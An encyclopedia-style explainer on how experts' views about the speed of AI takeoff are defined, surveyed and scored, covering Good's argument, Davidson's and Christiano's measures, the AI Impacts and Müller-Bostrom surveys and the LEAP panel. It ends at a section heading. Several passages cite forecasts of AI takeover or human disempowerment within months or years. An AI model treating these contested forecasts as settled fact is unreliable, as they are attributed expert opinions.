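# How expert disagreement about the speed of AI takeoff is elicited and recorded

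## What takeoff speed means and why experts disagree about it

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Takeoff speed means how fast that transition happens, or how sharply progress accelerates during it. Experts' estimates range from days to decades, and some experts doubt that the transition will happen at all. The speed matters in part because it affects how governments can respond. During a twenty-year takeoff, a government could pass laws and replace those that failed, but during a six-month takeoff it would have to rely on what it had prepared beforehand.

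The disagreement is largely about one feedback loop. AI companies use their own models to write code, filter training data and grade the output of other models. Using AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI is called AI R&D automation, and it ranges from partial help to full replacement of people. If it produces better models, those models can contribute more to the research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this loop in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that the leading companies were already using AI this way and that most participants expected them to do so more. The participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress would then accelerate or level off.

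### Good's argument

The idea is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known 1965 version begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reprinted at organism.earth). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind. The term now means a takeoff in which AI improves AI, each round faster than the last.

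Good's premises show that the machine can make a better machine, but not how long that takes. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. All the redesigns then fit inside two years, however many there are. Suppose instead that improvements get harder to find and each redesign takes 50% longer than the last, so the next three take 18, 27 and about 40 months. Machines still do all the work, and each is still better than its maker, but progress slows down. Much of the argument about takeoff speed is about which of these two patterns real redesigns will resemble.

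Good also began his account with a machine already more intelligent than any person, but later writers start earlier. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, starts with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI. A more advanced one might do 5% or 50%. An AI that can do anything people do could by definition do 100%, and it could work faster than people and run as millions of copies. The copies matter because top researchers are scarce. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the non-profit Forethought, as saying that the people behind today's biggest innovations in AI might number only in the "double digits".

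### Three things that "speed" can mean

Two people can agree about all of this and still talk past each other, because "fast" and "slow" can describe different quantities.

One measure of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from one level of capability to another. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) removed some of the ambiguity by defining both levels. In that report, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value,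 and ends when it could do all of them, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Assuming AI reaches the upper level by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than three years, and 80% that it lasts less than ten.

Those figures depend heavily on the starting point used to measure takeoff. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it is already speeding up its own development. When he measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, his estimated probability of a takeoff shorter than three years fell from about 50% to about 30%, even though his underlying views hadn't changed. A survey that didn't specify the starting point could record either number.

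"Speed" can also mean the rate of progress in a given year compared with some earlier rate. The evaluator METR measured something like this inside the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

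A multiplier also needs a baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the multiplier relative to a year earlier, while *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave it relative to the company's historical rate. These baselines match only if the company's pace a year earlier was still its historical rate.

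A takeoff's duration is the amount of progress needed divided by the yearly rate of progress. Davidson measures both in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years, and if it grew a hundredfold, two. He thinks it will probably grow more than fivefold each year during the takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. Two people who both expect a three-year takeoff may therefore still disagree, because one may expect AI to need more progress than the other does but also to progress faster.

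The last meaning of takeoff speed is how fast AI affects the economy. The usual reference is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise every one-year doubling would fall inside a four-year doubling and every takeoff would count as slow.

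"Slow" is relative here. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth a year, while doubling in four years takes sustained growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected this kind of slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one. Somebody would therefore build somewhat less capable AI first, and that AI would already transform the world, so large changes would arrive earlier in his "slow" takeoff than in a fast one.

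Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", objected to using output at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argued that the important point is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come years before growth picks up. Rival powers might hoard their best AI instead of selling it, and political or military takeover might require less than rebuilding the world economy. As a precedent, he said that by 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A commenter replied with national figures showing that the population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had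 thought, but he kept his general point.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano himself predicted very rapid progress very soon, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Such a takeover would come before world output had time to double over four years, so anyone watching for the doubling would see it too late or not at all.

Davidson expects takeoff to be fast on one measure and slow on another. He expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. But if the AI does what its makers intend, he expects about ten years between its use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%, because new technologies spread slowly, workers and organisations resist replacement, and people are wary of handing decisions to machines. Ten years is probably long enough for output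 to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson would therefore fall near the fast end on a questionnaire about capabilities, but probably on the slow side on one that used Christiano's test.

### Takeoff speed and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, while takeoff speed is how fast it moves from one level to the next. Someone may expect human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people across the board) a month later, or human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence twenty years after that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the "AI 2027" scenario as a takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. This combines a timeline (2027) with a takeoff speed (one year), and either could be wrong without the other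 being wrong.

In practice, people who expect human-level AI sooner also tend to expect a faster takeoff. Davidson's median assumption was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 computing operations with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered this to 10^31, which implies that such an AI arrives sooner, his estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%. If little work remains before AI reaches human level, the last stretch of that work may also be short.

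Timelines are also ambiguous. Mowshowitz lists six things a timeline can refer to, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, the point at which humans drop out of AI research, and a visible takeover. Forecasters also report different statistics. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the year in the title for a median.

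### Two clusters of opinion

Toner and colleagues observed that workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress and a plateau in AI capabilities, with AI still short of people in at least some key areas. Sources differ on the level at which a plateau would come, and some of the best-known sceptics about an intelligence explosion do not rely on a plateau in their arguments.

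"AI 2027" is the most prominent forecast in the fast cluster. It predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. By November 2026, the forecast was that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and no people than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The forecast put the chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

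Lifland and colleagues' largest single reason was METR's findings at Anthropic, which they take to imply that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then extended several trends, including the quality of AI's research judgement and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of these trends reached the level of a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They regard these extrapolations as cautious because several assume no further acceleration from automation. But even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. That is a reason to shorten forecasts and also to treat the revised model as tentative.

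Davidson gives one reason that the gap in training computation between an AI that can do little and one that can do everything may be small. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large takes about ten times the computation to train. If the gap between the two AIs is similar, it is a factor of 10 rather than 10,000. He also gives a reason to expect a large gap. People have since automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, most of it in agriculture, by methods that came nowhere near automating the rest.

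Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the slower cluster's view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

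Narayanan applied the view to new evidence in 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI had taken over. He argued that AI can automate tasks without automating a process, automate a process without speeding up progress, and speed up progress without coming close to an intelligence explosion. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He also points to science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress, by most measures, has slowed. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential work between tasks that is hard to write down. People would therefore remain a bottleneck, which he thinks is good because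 it keeps them in control.

Others see the bottleneck in computing power or data. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that automated research would not drive enormous progress by itself, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson called limited computing power the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software. They disagree about data. Erdil doubts that an AI can reason its way to facts about the world that it has not observed, and Davidson replies that, at least for AI research, the companies produce the relevant data themselves.

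Experts in the same cluster agree less than its label suggests. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the fast view into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. A person can accept the first claim without accepting the other two. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much METR's findings show even about the first claim. He had largely confirmed the findings in an earlier explainer, but he grew less comfortable with that position and now thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. He also argues that the findings do not bear on the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence, because people with long timelines usually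 think the obstacle is something like collecting data outside AI research. He has a point, because measuring how fast Anthropic improves its models does not show whether an AI that excels at AI research will excel at medicine or manufacturing.

### Why researchers ask people for their beliefs

Takeoff speed is hard to measure directly instead of collecting opinions about it, because no AI has yet gone through a takeoff. Nobody can estimate a frequency from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Historical comparisons with the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human brain are also disputed.

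There is little direct evidence, and companies hold most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Toner and colleagues doubt that more data would end the argument, because each cluster can use its assumptions to explain away awkward results as temporary. They also reported broad agreement in the workshop that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. Proof may come too late for governments to prepare, so in the meantime they have to work from judgements.

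Elicitation is drawing out people's beliefs by a set procedure, so that others can compare and record them. Unlike when quotations are collected, everyone answers the same question, preferably with a probability or a date, and often with written reasons. Researchers first have to turn a vague claim such as "takeoff will be fast" into a question with a definite answer, which they call operationalization. Christiano's doubling test and Davidson's 20%-to-100% interval both operationalize that claim. Kokotajlo's complaint about output shows the usual problem, which is that a definite question can still miss what the people answering it care about.

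Researchers must also decide whom to ask. AI specialists know the technology, but they may have a stake in it, and knowing how a system works is a different skill from forecasting its future. Many studies therefore include superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments but are usually not AI specialists. Their record comes from questions that were resolved during a tournament, and neither group has ever forecast a takeoff and then seen the result.

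## Large surveys of AI researchers

The simplest way to collect expert beliefs about takeoff is to email the same questionnaire to thousands of AI researchers. Each person answers once, alone, usually in about a quarter of an hour. This is cheap and reaches people whom no workshop would invite, but respondents cannot ask what a question means, hear a counterargument or change their minds later. (The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answers in repeated waves instead.)

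AI Impacts ran the main series of surveys with outside academics in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the last two in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and was, as far as they knew, the largest ever of AI researchers.

### From a mailing list to a number

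Organisers need a sampling frame, the list of people they could invite. For the 2023 survey, the team took everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked and the rest bounced. Anyone can check such a list, and it doesn't depend on whom the organisers know. But using publication as the test of expertise leaves out engineers at AI companies who don't publish and most economists who study automation.

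The invitation matters because people with strong views may be the keenest to reply. The emails gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another, found that the paid group replied much more often, and then offered the money to everyone. The response rate was 15%, against 17% in 2022 and 21% in the 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

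Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, but the 85% who didn't reply may think differently. To check, the team looked up public information on random samples of people who had and had not replied. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, and researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Most of the characteristics checked had no significant link with forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The team didn't report the same check for the takeoff answers, where the shortage of industry staff could matter more because companies hold most of the direct evidence about AI R&D automation. Overrepresentation of enthusiasts is less of a concern, since only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would come.

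AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave each person a random subset of its questions to keep the survey short. Nobody saw more than one of the three questions about takeoff, which received 299, 298 and 282 answers. The largest survey of AI researchers therefore contains about 300 opinions on any one takeoff question. Random assignment makes those 300 a fair sample of everyone who replied, though the margin of error on a percentage is still as much as six points either way.

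The software also assigned question wordings at random. For questions about dates, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and (usually) 50 years. Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, which here starts at zero in the present and rises towards 100%. Write F₁(t) for the first person's fitted probability that the milestone arrives within t years, F₂(t) for the second person's, and so on. The fitting procedure picks the parameters that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. The combined forecast is the average of all N curves:

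F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year when the average probability given for a milestone reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, just as it would be if all three had said 50%. The date therefore doesn't show how much people disagree, and a different way of averaging can give a different date.

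Respondents answer the takeoff questions by typing a probability or choosing a range. The team reports the median, or middle answer, without needing to fit curves.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13

The takeoff questions closely resemble one in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Müller and Bostrom thought that terms such as "human-level" and "singularity" would put some people off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. To find out how fast experts expected AI to move past that level, they asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist one day, and to give the chance of "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival.

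The median answers were 10% and 75%. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely but superintelligence within thirty years quite probable. The answers look different when divided among the four groups they had invited:

| Group | Replied | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
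| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) had chosen to work on building human-level AI. They were also the most likely to reply, so they supplied 42% of the answers and pulled up the overall median. Weighting the four groups equally gives an average median probability of 64% for superintelligence within thirty years. The median among the most-cited authors was 50%. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who ran a survey of his own, complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that these 29 most-cited authors were the only leading experts in AI among the 170 respondents.

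Some people refused to take part because they rejected the premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, replied that the questionnaire was biased and that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not support the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but Müller and Bostrom accepted that three answers could not settle it. Refusals like Dreyfus's are a problem for any survey of this kind, because the median then comes only from people who accept the question.

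Surveys have treated answers of "never" differently. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never", and the published averages exclude them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues instead entered "never" as 100 million years so that the answer still counted.

The phrase "greatly surpasses" is also vague. Respondents might disagree about whether a machine that did everything people do at twice the speed would qualify. Müller and Bostrom advised treating the results with some caution, since they had set out to gauge opinion and not to produce well-founded predictions.

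### Three rounds of the same questions

Grace and colleagues borrowed the term "high-level machine intelligence" in 2016 but raised the bar. In their surveys it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One of their takeoff questions presents an argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI does nearly all research and development, the argument goes, its improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated the chance that the argument was broadly correct:

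| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The 2016 column comes from the original paper. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 2016 figures that differ by a point in two rows. A chart in the journal article reverses the percentage ranges, pairing "quite likely" with 0–20%, so AI Impacts' own pages are a safer source for the spread of answers.

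In all three years, the median researcher gave the argument an even chance, and this is how the results are usually summarized. But only about a fifth to a quarter of respondents chose "about even", and the rest were spread across the whole scale. Because the middle category can be grouped with either side, the same answers can also be described in opposite ways. In 2023, 53% of respondents thought the argument had at least an even chance of being right, and 71% thought it had at most an even chance.

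Opinion barely changed in seven years. The share choosing "likely" or "quite likely" went from 29% to 33% and back to 29%, a change small enough to be sampling error. Of the individual answers, "likely" changed most, rising nine points and then falling six.

Agreement is harder to interpret because the argument begins with "if" and its conclusion contains "could". Someone might think it correct and still doubt that an explosion will happen, perhaps because they doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research. The question also concerns technology as a whole, so a researcher who expects AI to improve explosively while factories and laboratories lag behind might reasonably answer "unlikely".

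The two other questions ask for probabilities directly, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists. The median probability of a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty in every round. The median probability of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years in every round. The thirty-year figure rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and stayed there. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls these results remarkably stable.

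Respondents again disagreed widely around the medians. In 2016, the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines within two years, and from 5% to 50% for the technological speed-up. The first range runs from all but ruling out a fast takeoff to having good reason to prepare for one.

A median of 60% after thirty years leaves 40% for other outcomes, which respondents were not asked to describe. Some may expect a plateau near human level, while others may expect steady progress that still falls short of "vastly better" after three decades. Both forecasts appear in the results only as a lower probability.

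Respondents came to expect human-level AI sooner without becoming noticeably more inclined to expect a fast takeoff. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last shift, of thirteen years, happened in a little over one year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents may see the arrival date and the speed of takeoff as separate matters, although Davidson's model ties earlier arrival to faster takeoff. Or the measure may be too coarse. People tend to give round numbers such as 10% and 20%, so the median can stay at a round number while many of the answers around it change.

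The 2023 takeoff answers appear to be the latest in the series, so they predate most of the evidence on AI R&D automation from 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People may hold this policy view whether they expect a takeoff in one year or in twenty.

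### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The strongest reason for caution comes from an experiment within the surveys. Some respondents received a different question about human-level AI, which asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Under both wordings, respondents were told to consider only what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

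In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The gap between the two dates was 69 years, compared with 77 in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey. Introducing the 2023 results, AI Impacts wrote that the two questions had "as always" received very different answers.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause. They write that if both phrases describe the same event, the difference looks like a framing effect, in which a change in wording alone changes the answer. But they also point to real differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about labour had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had been asked to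 name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People may well have given later dates because they had just pictured the hardest job to automate. The most common suggestions for that job came from computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work.

One of those preliminary questions, about when the job of AI researcher would be automated, bears directly on takeoff. In 2016 the forecast reached 50% after 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where respondents had taken their first degree. Respondents who were asked about tasks instead expected machines to be better than people at all of them, which must include AI research, after 45 years. The 2023 forecasts again put automation of this job later than high-level machine intelligence. Most theories of an intelligence explosion start with AI taking over AI research, so calculating takeoff speed from these dates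 would put the end of takeoff decades before its start.

The direct questions about takeoff don't require such subtraction, but they start from high-level machine intelligence, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents picture something less than its definition. A respondent who imagines a very capable assistant that still can't replace a surgeon will expect it to take a long time to get from there to "vastly better than humans at all professions". One who takes the definition literally starts with machines that already outperform every AI researcher, so for them much of the takeoff, as Davidson measures it, is over before the two-year period begins. Both may answer 10% while expecting quite different futures. The surveys never included a version of the two-year question that starts from full automation of labour, which would have shown how much these differing interpretations affect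 the answers.

Smaller wording changes also had large effects. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether people had first seen examples of unlikely events with their odds.

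Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects this large are a reason not to treat the answer to any one question as an accurate guide. But they note that averages of many noisy guesses have sometimes done well in other fields, and that AI researchers know the technology better than most people. Changes over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed nearly the same between surveys. The forecasts for both tasks and labour were earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and researchers from the two conferences in the older surveys gave similar answers to those from the venues the team had added.

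### How the choice of respondents decides the headline

Survey organisers choose who is asked as well as how the questions are worded. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, who were mainly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put a 50% chance on AGI by 2033, and the middle half gave years between 2031 and 2036. The questions covered the date of AGI, existential risk and the best use of resources, but not takeoff speed. One respondent raised it anyway, saying that many arguments for slower timelines are really about how long AI would take to spread through the economy after AGI arrives.

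The gap between the AI safety leaders' 2033 and the conference authors' 2047 may partly reflect differences between the surveys, not just between the groups. The AI safety leaders answered more than two years later, and their definition of AGI required AI that could automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, not every task. One figure is a median of individual dates, while the other comes from averaged curves. Early dates are also not unique to people who work on AI safety, since a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology found a median best guess of 2032 for AGI.

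The answers about catastrophe are easier to compare. The median AI safety leader estimated a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Grace and colleagues asked conference authors in 2023 about a similar outcome within the next hundred years, and the median was 5%. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because people who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it.

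A critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their agreement as a finding about the field. One of the organisers replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk and that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the essays, which is a better answer to the objection about the essays than to the one about the invitations.

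Even with a broad sampling frame, a survey's headline result depends on the mix of people in it. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, conference authors who had thought a lot about the risk of extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about a subject may improve a forecast, but worried people also think about it more, and the survey can't separate these two effects.

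Müller and Bostrom's results are the clearest evidence on takeoff itself, because all four groups answered the same question within about six months of one another. Müller and Bostrom would have reported a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI if they had invited only the people at the AGI conferences, and a 50% chance if they had invited only the most-cited authors.

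## A panel asked again and again

When the median answer changes between two surveys, either people have changed their minds or different people have replied. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations with a panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts and how to score them, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute plans a new survey, or wave, about once a month for at least three years. Each wave has five or six questions, and some will repeat every year.

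### Who sits on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's design and first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They wanted the kind of people policymakers consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff of leading AI companies and think-tank researchers. They also let invitees recommend others, asking for two people the invitee expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel.

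Over the three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

Few busy people will commit to a monthly survey. Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the invitation lists, 280 (about 7%) took part, including only 3.5% of the industry staff. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the makeup of the invited group, which barely changed the headline results. But weighting works only if the company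 staff who joined think like those who didn't, and it can't make up for the questions that several panelists skip because they have inside information.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasts can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Respondents to the AI Impacts questionnaire usually spent about a third as long as the median expert. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third.

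### Quantiles and written reasons

For many numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. For the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median expert answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gives those figures thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%, a 50% chance that it will be below 18%, and a 25% chance that it will be above 28%.

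The scoring rule rewards people for stating these percentiles honestly. If a forecaster gives the figure q for the percentile α (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and the outcome turns out to be x, the penalty is

α × (x − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − α) × (q − x) if it is below.

At the 25th percentile, the scoring rule penalizes a forecast that is too high three times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. Forecasters therefore do best by giving the figure that they think the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below, which is their 25th percentile.

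Panelists also write rationales, and the best ones win prizes too. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales, including over 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. Readers can often learn more about a disagreement from the rationales than from the numbers, as the question on speed illustrates.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

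| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people still make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
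| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | As fast and reliable as most people in any American home | Better than most people in any home in the world |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. Panelists predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of progress.

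The average expert predicted 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, leaving about half for moderate. Superforecasters predicted 14% for rapid, and the public 26%. This was one of the few questions where the public expected faster progress than the experts did.

These answers measure takeoff speed only loosely, because the scenarios describe the level AI reaches by a fixed date. Someone who expects a three-month takeoff in 2032 would predict few votes for "rapid", while someone who expects steady gains until 2030 and then a plateau might predict many.

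In their rationales, panelists who expected rapid progress pointed to steady gains from larger models and to the possibility of AI improving itself. Those who expected slow progress cited energy, training data, reliability and the difficulty of robotics, and many thought language models would need a fundamental change of design to reach even the moderate scenario. Some panelists drew opposite conclusions from the same few years. One wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the last three years "qualitatively immense".

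Panelists also sorted the same forecast into different scenarios. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. Two panelists extended METR's trend and concluded that by about 2030 AI would be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months. One called that moderate progress, and the other gave it as a reason to expect the rapid scenario. A third thought the moderate scenario was achievable in 2025 with existing technology, except perhaps for the robots. Some of the spread in the answers therefore comes from how panelists read the scenarios rather than what they expect to happen.

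### A predicted share of votes is not a probability

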